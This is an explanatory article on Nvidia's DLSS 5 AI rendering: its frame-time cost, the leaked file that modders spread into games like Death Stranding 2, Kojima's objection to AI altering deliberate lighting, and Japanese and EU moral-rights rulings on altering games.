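DLSS 5 increased the time per frame from 4.2 milliseconds (240 frames a second) to 11.8 milliseconds (85 frames a second). It therefore added about 7.6 milliseconds, or more if the card could have run faster than the game's limit. An extra 7.6 milliseconds is nearly half the time available for a frame at 60 frames a second, and roughly seven times what DLSS 4 needs to generate an extra frame on the same card.

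The time DLSS 5 takes depends mostly on the size of the final picture. Turning down the game's settings speeds up the game's own drawing but leaves DLSS 5 with just as many pixels to process, which is why going from maximum to Low gained TechSpot only 9 frames a second. Upscaling barely helps because DLSS 5 works on the enlarged frame. DLSS 5 can add more time than a player saves by using the older kind of DLSS.

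PC Gamer's *I've found DLSS 5 can slash frame rates by up to 73%* tested an RTX 5080, one step below the 5090, at 1440p (2,560 by 1,440 pixels) and 4K. The percentage lost depends heavily on how fast the game ran before. An extra 7.6 milliseconds per frame takes a game from 240 frames a second to 85, a loss of 65%, but takes one running at 60 down to 41, a loss of 31%. *NBA 2K27* is a light game that an RTX 2060 from 2019 can run well. A more demanding game would lose a smaller percentage but end up with fewer frames a second.

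Nvidia's own figures are much higher because they count generated frames. It advertised up to 370 frames a second at 4K on the RTX 5090, with ray tracing (a slower, more accurate way of calculating light) and the Ultra settings. TechSpot's *This Is How DLSS 5 Actually Performs (According to Nvidia)* points out that, according to the footnotes to Nvidia's charts, the game drew only one frame in six and AI made the other five. Dividing Nvidia's figures by six gives a rough estimate of how many frames the game drew.

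| Card | Output resolution | Frames shown per second | Frames drawn per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 4K | 370 | about 62 |
| RTX 5080 | 4K | 233 | about 39 |
| RTX 5090 | 1440p | 590 | about 98 |
| RTX 5080 | 1440p | 410 | about 68 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 1440p | 350 | about 58 |
| RTX 5070 | 1440p | 260 | about 43 |

The game would draw somewhat more frames with frame generation off, because generating frames takes time too. The drawn frames, not the generated ones, determine how quickly the game reacts when the player presses a button. At 4K, an RTX 5080 owner would see very smooth movement, but the game would respond roughly as it would at 39 frames a second. Electricity use also goes up considerably, according to Andermahr's test for the German site ComputerBase, *Nvidia DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 analyisert*.

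These numbers are already going out of date. Nvidia promised faster models for the autumn, and has since advertised a neural rendering model that is twice as fast, as well as DLSS 5 for *Hogwarts Legacy*. If the new model halved the 7.6 milliseconds, TechSpot's 85 frames a second would become about 125. At launch, DLSS 5 officially required an RTX 50 card, the generation Nvidia released in 2025. 2K, the publisher of *NBA 2K27*, gives the same requirement on its support page. Nvidia had said repeatedly that older cards would not get DLSS 5, but by 4 September it had promised support for the previous generation, the RTX 40 cards, once it had finished optimizing for the RTX 50 cards. Andermahr thinks the fierce criticism contributed to the reversal.

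### How the official version looks

Reviewers mostly liked how DLSS 5 looked in *NBA 2K27*. Andermahr found the picture clearly better in some situations, especially in faces, and saw no graphical errors. Tom's Guide saw no "fizzing" or ghosting around fine textures such as hair, which upscalers have often handled badly, and declared the uncanny valley dead. This was better than the March footage suggested, since TweakTown had noticed ghosting in Nvidia's own promotional clips.

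The changes were also smaller than in March. TechSpot thought Nvidia had "seriously toned down" the effect. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms DLSS 5's official release date, it's out this week*, a preview based on Nvidia's demonstration, describes the improvement as subtle until all the small changes add up. Andermahr thought the difference was rather slight during play, when the camera is further from the players' faces. Someone who mostly watches the ball would therefore gain little for losing more than half of the frame rate. HotHardware admired nearly everything about Nvidia's picture of Cunningham but thought his curly hair "could use some work".

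DLSS 5 also can't fix blurry textures or crude shapes, as Jon Peddie Research notes. Nvidia recommends ray tracing because better lighting in the original frame gives the model more information to work with. More realistic skin can make a crude face look worse. In *Oblivion Remastered*, whose characters keep some of the awkwardness of the 2006 original, Tom's Hardware found that the March version made the characters look far more uncanny.

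Notebookcheck calls *NBA 2K27* "only a drop in the bucket" and wants to see DLSS 5 in other genres. The game is also about the easiest test Nvidia could have chosen, because Visual Concepts scans real athletes and its artists were already trying to make the game look like a television broadcast. Players can check the result by comparing Cunningham's face with footage of a Pistons game. *Death Stranding 2* also uses scanned actors, but there is no real footage to show how Sam should look in a landscape that Kojima's team invented and lit for effect.

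## How DLSS 5 was added to Death Stranding 2 without its makers

DLSS 5 leaked a week before Nvidia released it. In late August 2026, some people could already play *NBA 2K27* through early access, and their copies included a file containing the new system. Wilson, in *DLSS 5 has leaked, giving modders free reign to test it*, credits the discovery to a Twitter user called renan_maniero. Connor (2026) reported it on 27 August in *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 Neural Rendering tech has been found*.

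The file was a DLL, or dynamic-link library, a package of code that a program loads while it runs. It also contained the model's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine how it processes a picture. Anyone with the file could therefore run the model at home without Nvidia's permission.

Modders first got DLSS 5 working in *Control*, a 2019 action game by Remedy, using RenoDX, a modding tool known mainly for improving the brightness and colour of games. According to DSOGaming, the first public version of RenoDX with DLSS 5 worked only in *Control*. A newer version soon worked in any game with high-quality upscaling, and by 29 August modders had tried DLSS 5 in dozens of games, as TechSpot's *Nvidia DLSS 5 is getting modded into just about every game* (2026) reports. They had also got it running on RTX 40 cards, days before Nvidia promised to support those cards.

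The mod included sliders that Nvidia had meant for developers. Wilson mentions intensity (how strongly the changes apply), style, and automatic masking of skin, which marks the skin in a picture so that the effect can be applied to it or kept off it. In a test that DSOGaming describes, the effect slowed *Control* from 91 frames a second to 50 on an RTX 5090.

Modding continued after Nvidia officially released DLSS 5 on 3 September. Four days later, Digital Foundry's *DLSS 5 Mod Shifts Load to Second GPU, Doubling Frame-Rates and Latency* (2026) reported that the file from *NBA 2K27* had quickly spread to a wide range of other games.

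### Why one game's file works in another

Modders can move DLSS 5 from one game to another much more easily than most parts of a game. Moving the heroine of *Control* into *Death Stranding 2* is hard because the two games store their shapes, materials and movements differently. DLSS 5 needs little more than the finished frame and its motion vectors, which games with DLSS upscaling already supply. Nvidia also didn't train a separate model for each game, so the same model can process *Death Stranding 2* or a basketball game.

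DLSS 5 depends so little on the rest of the game that one mod runs the AI on a second graphics card while the first draws the game, as Nvidia did in its March demonstration. TechSpot's *Modders have already found two ways to make DLSS 5 playable* gives results for *The Blood of Dawnwalker* with two mid-range cards. In DLAA mode, the game ran at 67 to 70 frames a second without DLSS 5 and at 44 with it on the same card. Moving the AI work to the second card brought the game back to 67 to 70. But the picture takes twice as long to reach the screen, according to Digital Foundry.

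Upscaling support makes it easier to add DLSS 5 to a game, but it soon proved unnecessary. DSOGaming recommended another mod that enables DLSS 5 even in games without any DLSS, presumably by substituting for the data those games don't provide. A studio therefore can't count on keeping DLSS 5 out of its game by leaving out Nvidia's older features.

Kojima Productions had included them anyway, which made *Death Stranding 2* easy to modify. Overclock3D's *Absurd Framerates* reports that update 1.9 added a mode in which AI makes up to five of every six frames. But official support for DLSS 5 would also involve choosing one of Nvidia's three models and how strongly to apply it, and nobody at the studio had made those choices for the modded version.

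### The pictures that people sent to Kojima

Neither Nvidia nor Kojima Productions appears to have announced DLSS 5 support for *Death Stranding 2* since the podcast, so the pictures that people sent to Kojima almost certainly came from a mod. Parker may be right to presume that Kojima meant the leaked version, but by October modders also had the file from the finished *NBA 2K27*. It is therefore safer to call the pictures unofficial than leaked. *How To Mod NVIDIA DLSS 5 Neural Rendering Into Unsupported Games* (Killian, 2026) covered a lighter version of DLSS 5 on 17 October, but that version probably came too late to have produced the pictures.

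The images can't be traced from coverage of the podcast. Parker writes that Kojima had been sent images of his game with DLSS 5, and Tagliaferri mentions discussions about its use on the game, but neither identifies a particular image. It is unknown who made the images, what settings they used or which characters appeared. The only description of the result is one Kojima passed on, that the game looked "a little odd", which doesn't show whether DLSS 5 had altered Norman Reedus's face, the light around him, or both.

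In March 2026, two days before *Death Stranding 2* came to PC, an account called TheGameVerse posted a picture comparing characters from two games. According to Rasidi, one half shows Reedus as Sam, just as the game renders him, and the other shows Grace Ashcroft from *Resident Evil Requiem* with DLSS 5 on. The picture is easy to mistake for an example of DLSS 5 applied to *Death Stranding 2*, but only Grace's half uses it. It went viral as an argument that good artists don't need DLSS 5, and one commenter pointed out that a PlayStation 5 had rendered Sam, while Nvidia had needed two RTX 5090s for Grace.

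Nvidia's defenders replied that the comparison was unfair because Sam's half came from a pre-rendered cutscene, while Grace's showed ordinary play. They were wrong about the pre-rendering, because *Death Stranding 2* renders its cutscenes in real time, but right that a cutscene has an advantage. Its camera follows a planned path, so artists can place lights to suit it, which they can't do when the player controls the camera.

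### What DLSS 5 did to other games

Modded images of other games suggest what Kojima may have seen. In *Control*, according to Gizmodo, DLSS 5 gave the heroine, Jesse, facial lines that made her look older than about 35, and turned her red hair closer to burgundy. The game takes place in drab grey offices with occasional flashes of orange and red, and Gizmodo argues that Remedy gave Jesse red hair to mark her as a force of disruption. Kojima's complaint about lighting is nearly the same, because in both cases a colour or shadow that the model processes as a visual detail had a purpose in the story.

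*Modders Have Been Playing Around With DLSS 5* (Parrish, 2026) quotes a post about *The Last of Us Part II*, which also looks realistic and so might seem a good match for DLSS 5. The post, by someone who appears to have worked on the character art team at the game's developer, Naughty Dog, explains that the team paints its textures by hand, instead of relying on photographs, because photorealism was never the aim. Viewers can easily miss this kind of choice, and an AI model trained on pictures of the real world can easily remove it.

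*Death Stranding 2* is probably a better match, because its makers scanned real actors and wanted to keep their expressions. Parrish found many people who were impressed by DLSS 5, especially in games about real people such as *NBA 2K27*, but one Reddit user complained that it kept "putting the same face types on people". A generic face would be a more obvious failure with Reedus than with an invented character, since many players know what he looks like.

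The worst results came from stylized games. Creative Bloq wrote that Cloud Strife, the hero of *Final Fantasy VII*, looked like "Scarlett Johansson in a Mötley Crüe wig". People called the picture "Claude Strife", a pun on the AI model Claude.

### How far to trust modded pictures

None of these pictures is good evidence of how an official version of *Death Stranding 2* would look. TechSpot describes the leaked file as unfinished and reports that modders could use only one of Nvidia's three planned presets. But the file came from a game people were already playing, a week before the launch, so it may have been nearly final. Reviewers found the official effect in *NBA 2K27* much subtler than in March, but that may have had as much to do with the developer's settings as with any improvement in the model.

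The settings are a bigger problem because modders could set the intensity as high as they liked. Wilson warns that some may have used the maximum to make a game look bad and go viral. PC Gamer's *'Claude Strife'* says that the "Claude Strife" picture apparently shows DLSS 5 at extreme settings, and that the technology could look alright when used subtly. A player quoted by Creative Bloq went to the same place in the game and got a similar result, including the lipstick. His test suggests that the picture wasn't a fake, but it doesn't show that a developer would choose those settings.

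Some modders ran the model more than once per frame, which Nvidia doesn't offer. A YouTuber ran it twice in *Rise of the Tomb Raider*, which TweakTown says improved the picture slightly and cut the frame rate from 350 to 95. Another modder ran it three times and advertised the result as "manmade horrors beyond your comprehension".

Modding can also make DLSS 5 look weaker than it is. Some mods save time by running the model on the smaller picture, before upscaling, which DSOGaming notes may weaken the effect. Andermahr, in *DLSS 5 per Mod in TLoU II ausprobiert*, found that modded DLSS 5 could look impressive or exaggerated. A single screenshot without its settings is therefore poor evidence for either side.

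Some of these mistakes would probably remain in an official version, though. A *Halo* player complained that DLSS 5 struggled with a character who is completely blue, including her face. The official version also has to infer whether a colour comes from the skin or the light, but a developer who noticed the mistake could mask her face or turn the effect down.

With a mod, nobody from the studio can make that correction. Modded images are therefore better evidence about what Kojima disliked, someone else changing the work, than about what DLSS 5 does when a game's own developers use it.

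### The right of integrity in Japan

Kojima Productions could in principle sue over a mod that changes its game. In Japan, it would probably rely on the right of integrity, one of the moral rights in copyright law. Moral rights protect an author's personal connection to a work and are separate from the economic right to sell copies.

Article 20 of Japan's Copyright Act lets authors object to changes made to their work against their will, even if the changes don't harm their honour or reputation. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, only requires countries to protect authors from changes that would cause such harm. Article 20 has exceptions, including one for changes that are unavoidable given the nature of the work and the way people use it.

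The person named on the box isn't always the legal author. Under Article 15, a company is the author of a work its staff create as part of their duties if the company initiated the work and publishes it under its own name, and no contract or work rule provides otherwise. Authors can't transfer their moral rights, even when they sell the copyright.

Kojima Productions, rather than Kojima, therefore probably holds the right of integrity (the right to object to changes) in *Death Stranding 2*, although Sony's role as publisher could complicate this. This makes little practical difference while Kojima runs the studio. It matters more for *Metal Gear*, which he made as an employee of Konami. Konami presumably holds the right in those games, and it remade *Metal Gear Solid 3* without him.

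### The Tokimeki Memorial ruling

Konami also won the leading Japanese case on altering a game, which concerned the 1990s dating simulation *Tokimeki Memorial*. Kojima worked on its spin-offs. The player guides a boy through three years of high school. His scores for qualities such as schoolwork, fitness and looks rise and fall with the player's choices and help decide whether the girl he likes will fall for him. Another company imported and sold memory cards with saved data in which these scores were already very high. Some of the data let the player start just before the end of the story.

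On 13 February 2001, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that using the cards infringed Konami's right of integrity. It reasoned that the scores express the hero's character, so changing them altered that character and took the story beyond the range set in the game, even though the cards didn't rewrite the game's program. The court held the seller liable for distributing cards that were useful only for altering the game, with the intention that customers would use them.

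The picture in *Death Stranding 2* varies because players are always changing something, but Kojima's team decided the range of possible pictures. A face that DLSS 5 has relit is arguably outside that range.

A later case is closer to DLSS 5 because it was about a character's appearance. In 2004, the Tokyo High Court found that a company had infringed the right of integrity in the fighting game *Dead or Alive 2* by selling data that let players see one of the fighters naked.

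### Sony v Datel

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a narrower view in *Sony v Datel* on 17 October 2024, but it was answering a different question. Datel sold cheating software for Sony's PlayStation Portable console. In the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*, the software gave players unlimited use of a speed boost that the game normally restricts. It ran alongside the game and changed values the game had stored in the console's memory, without changing the game's code.

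Sony argued that this altered its program without authorization. The court held that the EU's directive on computer programs protects a program's code but not the values the program stores in memory while running, as long as those values don't allow anyone to reproduce the program. The directive therefore didn't cover Datel's changes.

The ruling makes it harder to challenge DLSS 5 as a change to a game's program, since the model works on the picture that the program produces. But a game's pictures can have their own copyright protection as artistic works, and the court didn't decide whether altering them is lawful. EU law also leaves moral rights largely to the member states. German law treats only people as authors and lets them object to distortions that endanger their legitimate interests in a work, so Kojima or his artists might have a personal claim in Germany that they lack in Japan.

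### What the rulings could mean for DLSS 5

No court appears to have applied these rulings to DLSS 5, so any conclusion is an inference. Kojima Productions could best argue that a mod changes the faces and lighting of *Death Stranding 2* against the studio's will, just as the memory cards changed the hero of *Tokimeki Memorial*. The *Dead or Alive 2* case suggests that a change of appearance can be enough.

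The argument is weaker against the people who make the software. The memory cards served only to alter one game, whereas RenoDX works with many games and Nvidia's file has an approved use in *NBA 2K27*. A judge might also hesitate to hold that players infringe the right of integrity by changing the picture on their own screens. Televisions also alter colour and movement, and it would be strange if viewers needed the director's permission to adjust those settings. Legal scholars in Japan disagree about how far the right extends to private use.

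Someone who posts altered pictures of the game online has less of an excuse, because the change is no longer private. But Kojima said only that he wouldn't want his work changed "too much". If his studio took the same view, it might have trouble showing that slight changes made by DLSS 5 were against its will. It would also have to sue its own fans, some of whom had shared the pictures to complain about them.

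Nvidia may have a simpler case than Kojima Productions, since modders were sharing copies of its own file. But it has a commercial interest in more games running DLSS 5, and it now offers the technology to modders itself. In November 2026, it added DLSS 5 to RTX Remix, its platform for remastering classic games, according to *NVIDIA's controversial DLSS 5 is coming to RTX Remix* (Meikleham, 2026).

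## Who decides how the game looks

In a game that officially supports DLSS 5, the developer, the player and Nvidia each control part of the final picture. A mod gives most of the developer's control to the player. Kojima said he might feel differently about AI if he were controlling it, so his view of the official version may depend on how much control it would give him.

### Who holds which control

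Nvidia trains the AI, so Nvidia decides what the system treats as realistic skin or believable daylight. Developers can't retrain it, but they can choose among its three models and use different ones for different scenes. In its launch article, Nvidia suggests one model for dense outdoor foliage and another for dramatic indoor scenes, or separate models for play and cutscenes. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I wanted to hate Nvidia’s DLSS 5 ‘AI filter’* thought Model A had more contrast, Model C brightened faces and objects, and Model B fell in between.

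The developer also sets how strongly the chosen model acts, using two controls. Structure Intensity covers fine details such as reflections, the scattering of light in skin, and ambient occlusion (the soft darkening in creases and corners that little light can reach). Tone Intensity covers broader changes in light and colour. Nvidia says that setting Tone Intensity to zero keeps the exact colours of the game's own frame.

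Masks determine where the changes apply. Automatic masks use AI to recognize what is in the picture, so the developer can strengthen the effect on the surroundings and limit it on people. They can also pick out the main character for separate treatment, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Gives Developers More Control Over Neural Rendering*. With the other kind of mask, the game marks particular objects, such as glassware or water droplets. Developers can also turn the effect off completely for an object they choose, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA showcases the detailed developer controls artists will have with DLSS 5*.

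Ordinary players get only the on-off switch. Modders also get the sliders, but PC Gamer's *DLSS 5 can be jammed into almost any game now* says they have less precise control over where the effect applies, probably because a precise mask requires the game to mark its own objects, which may not be available to a mod that works with almost any game.

| Decision | Official version | Modded version |
|---|---|---|
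| What the AI learns | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Which model to use | Developer | Player, if the mod allows it |
| How strong the changes are | Developer | Player |
| Automatic masks | Developer | Player, if the mod allows it |
| Masks for objects the game has marked | Developer | Probably nobody |
| On or off | Player | Player |

Most of these controls set how much the AI changes and where. Only the choice of model affects what kind of change it makes, and there are three models. A studio that dislikes how all three render an old man's skin can weaken the effect or keep it off him, but it can't retrain the models to render the skin differently. For that, it would have to ask Nvidia, which says developer feedback shapes its models.

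In March 2026, Huang said developers could see whether they wanted a "toon shader", which makes a game look like a cartoon, or a game "made of glass", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says gamers are 'completely wrong' about DLSS 5* (2026). The controls Nvidia described at the September launch include nothing like either.

### Kojima's argument about lighting

Kojima argues that he had a reason for lighting a scene as he did, and that the AI changes it without information about that reason, so it can spoil what he was trying to do.

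Good evidence suggests that Kojima had reasons for the lighting, at least where people are on screen. His staff studied how to light a living person and kept correcting the light on the actors. The evidence is weaker for the open landscape, which players see at whatever hour they arrive.

Jun Takeuchi, an executive at the Japanese publisher Capcom, made the point about reasons more strongly than Kojima did when he endorsed DLSS 5 in Nvidia's March announcement. He said his company makes games "where every shadow, texture and ray of light is crafted with intention", and evidently saw no conflict between that and DLSS 5.

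Nvidia would dispute part of the claim that the AI doesn't know the reason. According to TweakTown's *DLSS 5 was trained to 'preserve artistic intent'*, the system identifies characters, objects, materials and light, as well as the composition and mood of a shot. If it detects that a scene is gloomy, it might be able to keep it gloomy. But a scene can be gloomy because a character is grieving or because something is hiding in the corner, and a director would want different parts of it to stay dark in each case.

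The AI may do no harm even without information about why a light or shadow is there. Kojima's conclusion holds only if the AI changes the particular light or shadow that matters, and how often that happens seems to vary by game. Notebookcheck found that DLSS 5 made *Oblivion Remastered* much brighter and its colours cooler, and wrote that "it doesn't look like Oblivion".

Notebookcheck liked DLSS 5 much more in a modded version of *The Witcher 3*, a fantasy game about a monster hunter called Geralt. It thought DLSS 5 preserved the art direction very well, and that Geralt still looked like himself, "just with more scars and wrinkles on his face". But a monster hunter's scars suggest past fights, so if DLSS 5 drew new ones instead of sharpening those he had, it changed his history without the writers' involvement.

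Kojima needs to show only that the AI can spoil his lighting, and these examples suggest it can. His argument is strongest against a version that nobody at his studio has adjusted, which is almost certainly what he saw in the pictures people sent him. In an official version, someone who knew why a shadow was there could use the controls to preserve it.

### A face left in shadow

Suppose a woman in a cutscene stands in front of a pale wall with her face in shadow, because the director doesn't want the audience to know yet whether she is crying. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, her face is at 0.05 and the wall is at 0.30, so the wall is six times as bright. The AI has learned from pictures in which faces are usually easier to see. At full intensity, it brightens her face to 0.15 and the wall to 0.40.

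These numbers are invented, and so is the assumption below that an intensity of 30% moves the picture 30% of the way towards the full effect. The real model takes the developer's settings as an input, so its output may not be such a simple mix.

| Setting | Face | Wall | Wall compared with face |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLSS 5 off | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 times as bright |
| Full intensity | 0.15 | 0.40 | 2.7 times as bright |
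| 30% intensity | 0.08 | 0.33 | 4.1 times as bright |
| Full intensity, face masked | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 times as bright |

At full intensity, her face is three times as bright as the director wanted, so the audience can probably see the tears that the scene was meant to hide. If Tom's Guide is right that Model C brightens faces, the developer might get a better result from Model A, but neither model takes into account that the tears should stay hidden.

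Lowering the intensity to 30% makes the tears harder to see, but it also removes most of the improvement to her hair and clothes, which may have been the developer's reason for using DLSS 5. It still doesn't fully restore the shadow.

The mask keeps her face at 0.05, but the wall behind her is still brighter than before, so she looks darker against it than the director intended. The tears stay hidden, but a sad scene might now look sinister. To restore the balance, the developer would have to mask the wall too or set Tone Intensity to zero for the whole scene. With Tone Intensity at zero and no mask, the AI could still add fine detail to her face, such as the shine of a wet cheek.

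A careful developer could therefore protect this shadow by combining the controls. Someone would have to know that the shadow was deliberate, notice that DLSS 5 had changed it, and take the time to correct it, then repeat this for many other shadows in a long game. The work would be harder in *Death Stranding 2* because the weather and time of day carry over into cutscenes, so the wall might be bright for one player and dark for another.

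### One setting for a whole game

On 17 September 2026, Andermahr published a test of modded DLSS 5 in *The Last of Us Part II* that examined three settings separately: the intensity, the AI model (which the mod calls "style") and the strength of the colours. He summed up the results in English as "One config does not fit all".

This agrees with Liu's reason for offering developers several models. It also gives a developer's version an advantage over a mod, even if both use the same AI. Andermahr describes DLSS 5 in *NBA 2K27* as "Creator Intended" because the developer configured it the way it wanted. He adds that the developer was limited to the available options, which matters because they all come from Nvidia.

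Other testers have recommended moderate settings. PC Gamer's writer liked Model C at an intensity of about 60 to 70%, which he thought made scenes and characters look better than the originals without an overblown "very AI look". DSOGaming avoided extreme settings because they can cause obvious visual faults.

This is sensible advice for a whole game, but an average setting can still be wrong for a particular scene. In the invented example, an intensity of 65% would raise the woman's face from 0.05 to 0.115, more than doubling its brightness. The player would have no reason to suspect a mistake, since most of the game would look better.

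### The dispute over Grace Ashcroft

When Nvidia unveiled DLSS 5 in March 2026, much of the argument was about Grace Ashcroft's face in Capcom's *Resident Evil Requiem*. Many players thought the AI had given her a glamorous makeover. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says he understands where the DLSS 5 backlash*, critics compared her new look to the AI-generated pictures of attractive people on social media.

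Nvidia replied that DLSS 5 doesn't alter the shapes of objects. This doesn't really answer the complaint, because a face can look different without changing shape, as it does with make-up.

The day after the reveal, Paul Alcorn of Tom's Hardware asked Huang about the criticism that DLSS 5 made games look worse, made them look alike, or showed only Nvidia's view of how they should look. Huang said the critics were "completely wrong". According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that developers could fine-tune the AI to match their style and that it "doesn't change the artistic control".

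His answer is strongest against the charge that Nvidia was imposing its own view, since a developer can turn the effect down or leave it out. It is less convincing against the charge that games will look alike. If dozens of studios use the same three models, each can choose how strongly to apply Nvidia's idea of a realistic face, but that idea will be much the same for all of them. Players who said Grace looked worse were giving their opinion of a picture they had seen, and the controls don't make that opinion wrong.

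Huang was more conciliatory on Lex Fridman's podcast the following week. "I think their perspective makes sense," he said, adding that AI-generated content increasingly looks similar and "they're all beautiful", which is close to what people had been saying about Grace. He still insisted that DLSS 5 wasn't meant to have that effect, and said "it enhances, but it doesn't change anything".

That can't be literally true, because the summary of Nvidia's research paper, *DLSS 5*, describes the system as the first DLSS technology "to generate the final displayed appearance".

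Bethesda, which publishes the *Elder Scrolls* games, gave a better answer. Replying to a post by Digital Foundry, it called the footage "a very early look" and said its art teams would adjust the lighting and the final effect for each game. Henderson quotes its promise that all of this would be "under our artists’ control, and totally optional for players". This reply directly addresses the worry about control, but it also implies that the artists hadn't finished the images people were judging, so Nvidia's decision to show them looks hasty.

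Todd Howard, who heads Bethesda Game Studios, had already made the best case for DLSS 5 in Nvidia's announcement. He said it let a game's artistic style and detail come through without the usual limits of real-time rendering. Those limits can also keep artists from achieving the look they intended. Kojima wanted to do better with young women's faces next time, and he might find DLSS 5 useful for that if his staff could keep it from changing the lighting.

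Capcom was less forthcoming about Grace. In May, the game's producer, Masato Kumazawa, told Eurogamer it was "a positive" that so many players liked her original design and didn't want it to change. "It meant we got the design right," he said, in Nintendo Wire's version of the quote. VGC's *Resident Evil Requiem producer says DLSS 5 anger ‘shows we got Grace’s* also presents this as his response to the backlash. Wccftech's *Resident Evil Requiem Producer Dodges NVIDIA DLSS 5 Question* describes it as an evasion, which seems fair, because praising the face players wanted to keep does little to defend the new one.

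At least one studio, 4A Games, has since added official DLSS 5 support, in updates to *Metro 2033 Redux* and *Metro: Last Light Redux* released on 22 October 2026. According to Vecellio del Monego, in *Metro 2033 & Last Light*, neither the studio nor Nvidia had announced it, and people discovered it only after the updates came out. Much of both games takes place in dark tunnels under Moscow, where the player can hide from enemies in the shadows. A brighter picture could mislead players about where they are safe, so 4A Games has a practical reason to keep the shadows dark. It presumably thinks it can do that with DLSS 5 on.

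### Whether the studios' artists had a say

Huang told reporters that everything was in the "direct control" of the game developer. But a developer is a company, and the people who run it may disagree with the artists who light its scenes. This could matter a great deal to a lighting artist at a large publisher, though it makes little difference to Kojima, who runs his own studio.

Developers and artists at companies that had agreed to support DLSS 5, including Capcom and Ubisoft, told Henderson that they had known nothing about it before the reveal. "We found out at the same time as the public," said one Ubisoft developer. Some at Capcom were particularly shocked, because they considered the company very "anti-AI" and had seen that attitude on *Resident Evil Requiem*. They feared that the announcement might change Capcom's view of generative AI.

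Meanwhile, their executives praised DLSS 5 in Nvidia's announcement. Takeuchi spoke for Capcom, and Charlie Guillemot, co-chief executive of Ubisoft's Vantage Studios, said DLSS 5 was helping the team behind *Assassin's Creed Shadows* build "the kind of worlds we've always wanted to".

Henderson's sources are anonymous, and both companies employ thousands of people. A few artists could have worked on the demonstrations without their colleagues knowing. So his report is good evidence that some artists had no say in the announcement, but it doesn't show who approved Grace's new face, or whether any artist at Capcom did.

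More is known about Visual Concepts. Peter Kavic, a senior producer there, says in Nvidia's launch article that his team could set the overall tone and style to match the game's existing art direction, then adjust the detail on characters more precisely. His enthusiasm is weak evidence because he was helping to promote the product, but his description of the work shows that a studio can do what Bethesda promised, at least in a game already designed to look like television.

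### The actors' and athletes' faces

Kojima spoke about his own intentions, but many of the faces in *Death Stranding 2* belong to real people. An actor such as Norman Reedus has his own interest in how he looks in the game. If DLSS 5 made him look ten years older, he might mind even if Kojima liked the result.

Visual Concepts has faced this problem with its basketball players. Kavic says his team wants to treat the athletes' likenesses "with the utmost care", so it uses a "per pixel uplift control mask", which sets the strength of the effect separately for each point in the picture. In *NVIDIA Details How DLSS 5 Developer Controls Tame AI Over-Rendering*, Killian (2026) calls this the most interesting new detail in Nvidia's guidance for developers.

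The AI can also improve a likeness. In a comparison caption, HotHardware wrote that Anthony Edwards of the Minnesota Timberwolves "looks much more true to life with DLSS 5".

A studio can respect a person's likeness without asking permission to change it. Kavic and Nvidia describe the studio's care, but in the launch article they don't mention whether any athlete saw the new version of his face or agreed to it. It also isn't publicly known whether the *Death Stranding 2* actors' contracts cover AI changes to their scanned faces. Performers' contracts are usually confidential, and the actors agreed to be in the game before DLSS 5 existed. Even a contract that covered such changes would normally bind only the studio and the actor, not a stranger using a mod.

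### The player's own machine

Players who add DLSS 5 to a game can reply to Kojima that they are using their own computer and a game they paid for. The change affects nobody else's copy, and they can undo it whenever they like. Players have long adjusted a game's brightness, and many turn off effects such as motion blur that the artists added deliberately. The original also remains available, including on the PlayStation 5.

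Sometimes there is hardly any artistic intent to protect. PC Gamer's tester tried DLSS 5 in *Football Manager 26*, a game about running a football club. The game generates new young footballers as the years pass, so no artist lit their faces individually. He thought their portraits looked like plastic action figures, and DLSS 5 gave them a little more detail and realism. DSOGaming's reviewer used DLSS 5 in a game that looked bad by today's standards, found that the characters no longer looked flat or plastic, and thought you would "have to be blind" to prefer the original pictures.

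Yet players had objected loudly when Nvidia seemed to be overriding artists. In a passage from the test quoted in *Next-Level-Gaming*, ComputerBase's forum discussion of the article, Andermahr writes that players made it clear in the spring that they didn't want DLSS 5 to do things a game's developer hadn't intended. But by September the mods were everywhere, and "the internet" seemed comparatively unconcerned about what creators intended. One reader replied that some people simply don't care and that everyone has to decide for themselves.

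The people who complained in March may not be the ones who installed mods in September, but someone could reasonably do both. A player might resent a company presenting an altered Grace as an improvement and still enjoy altering her at home. That player would care about who makes the decision, which is also a large part of Kojima's complaint.

The case for player choice is weaker when the player has never seen the original. Someone who starts *Death Stranding 2* with modded DLSS 5 already on may not know that a face was in shadow, so they can't choose to keep it that way. The official switch is better here because the developer has had the chance to approve the picture with the effect on and off. With a mod, the player would have to turn the effect off now and then to see what it was changing.

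Kojima can still dislike the result, even if players are free to change how the game looks. In the remarks the press quoted, he said what he wouldn't want for his own work but didn't ask anyone to stop using DLSS 5. A player can accept that he means it and still leave the mod on.

Sharing the pictures, unlike making them, may lead other people to mistake them for the game Kojima's team made. Players could avoid most of that confusion by posting the original frame beside the altered one, with the settings they used.

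## Automatic restoration and remakes of older works

In remarks about old photographs, films and remakes quoted by GamingBolt, Kojima likens DLSS 5 to restoration. A restorer tries to recover how a work looked when it came out. Nothing in *Death Stranding 2* needed recovering, so using DLSS 5 on it is more like colourizing a film, which adds something the original never had.

### How people restore a film

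The archivist John Klacsmann told The Brooklyn Rail (2025) that preservation means copying a film so that it lasts, while restoration uses "active tools to bring the film back to its original state".

Restoring a film begins with a search for the best surviving copy. A film camera records on a negative, from which a laboratory makes the prints that cinemas show. Each generation of copying loses some sharpness, so *Keeping cinema alive through restoration and preservation*, by the film restoration company Resillion, recommends starting from the original negative or an early copy whenever possible. If the negative is lost, restorers may have to combine the best parts of several prints. The search can take years because, according to The Brooklyn Rail, every archive has stacks of film cans that its staff have barely managed to open.

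Next, a scanner photographs every frame. Restorers used to scan 16mm film at 2K and the wider 35mm film at 4K. According to an interview in Filmmaker Magazine, they now generally scan any negative at 4K because they can get a little more out of it. Films made with some early colour processes need a special scanner. In *The Digitization and Curation of Historical Colours in Photography and Film*, Watkins (2026) interviews Barbara Flueckiger, whose company Scan2Screen uses multispectral scanning, which records many narrow bands of colour instead of only red, green and blue.

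A 4K restoration made from the original negative doesn't need AI to enlarge the image. It looks sharper than an old DVD because the negative contains detail that the DVD couldn't store.

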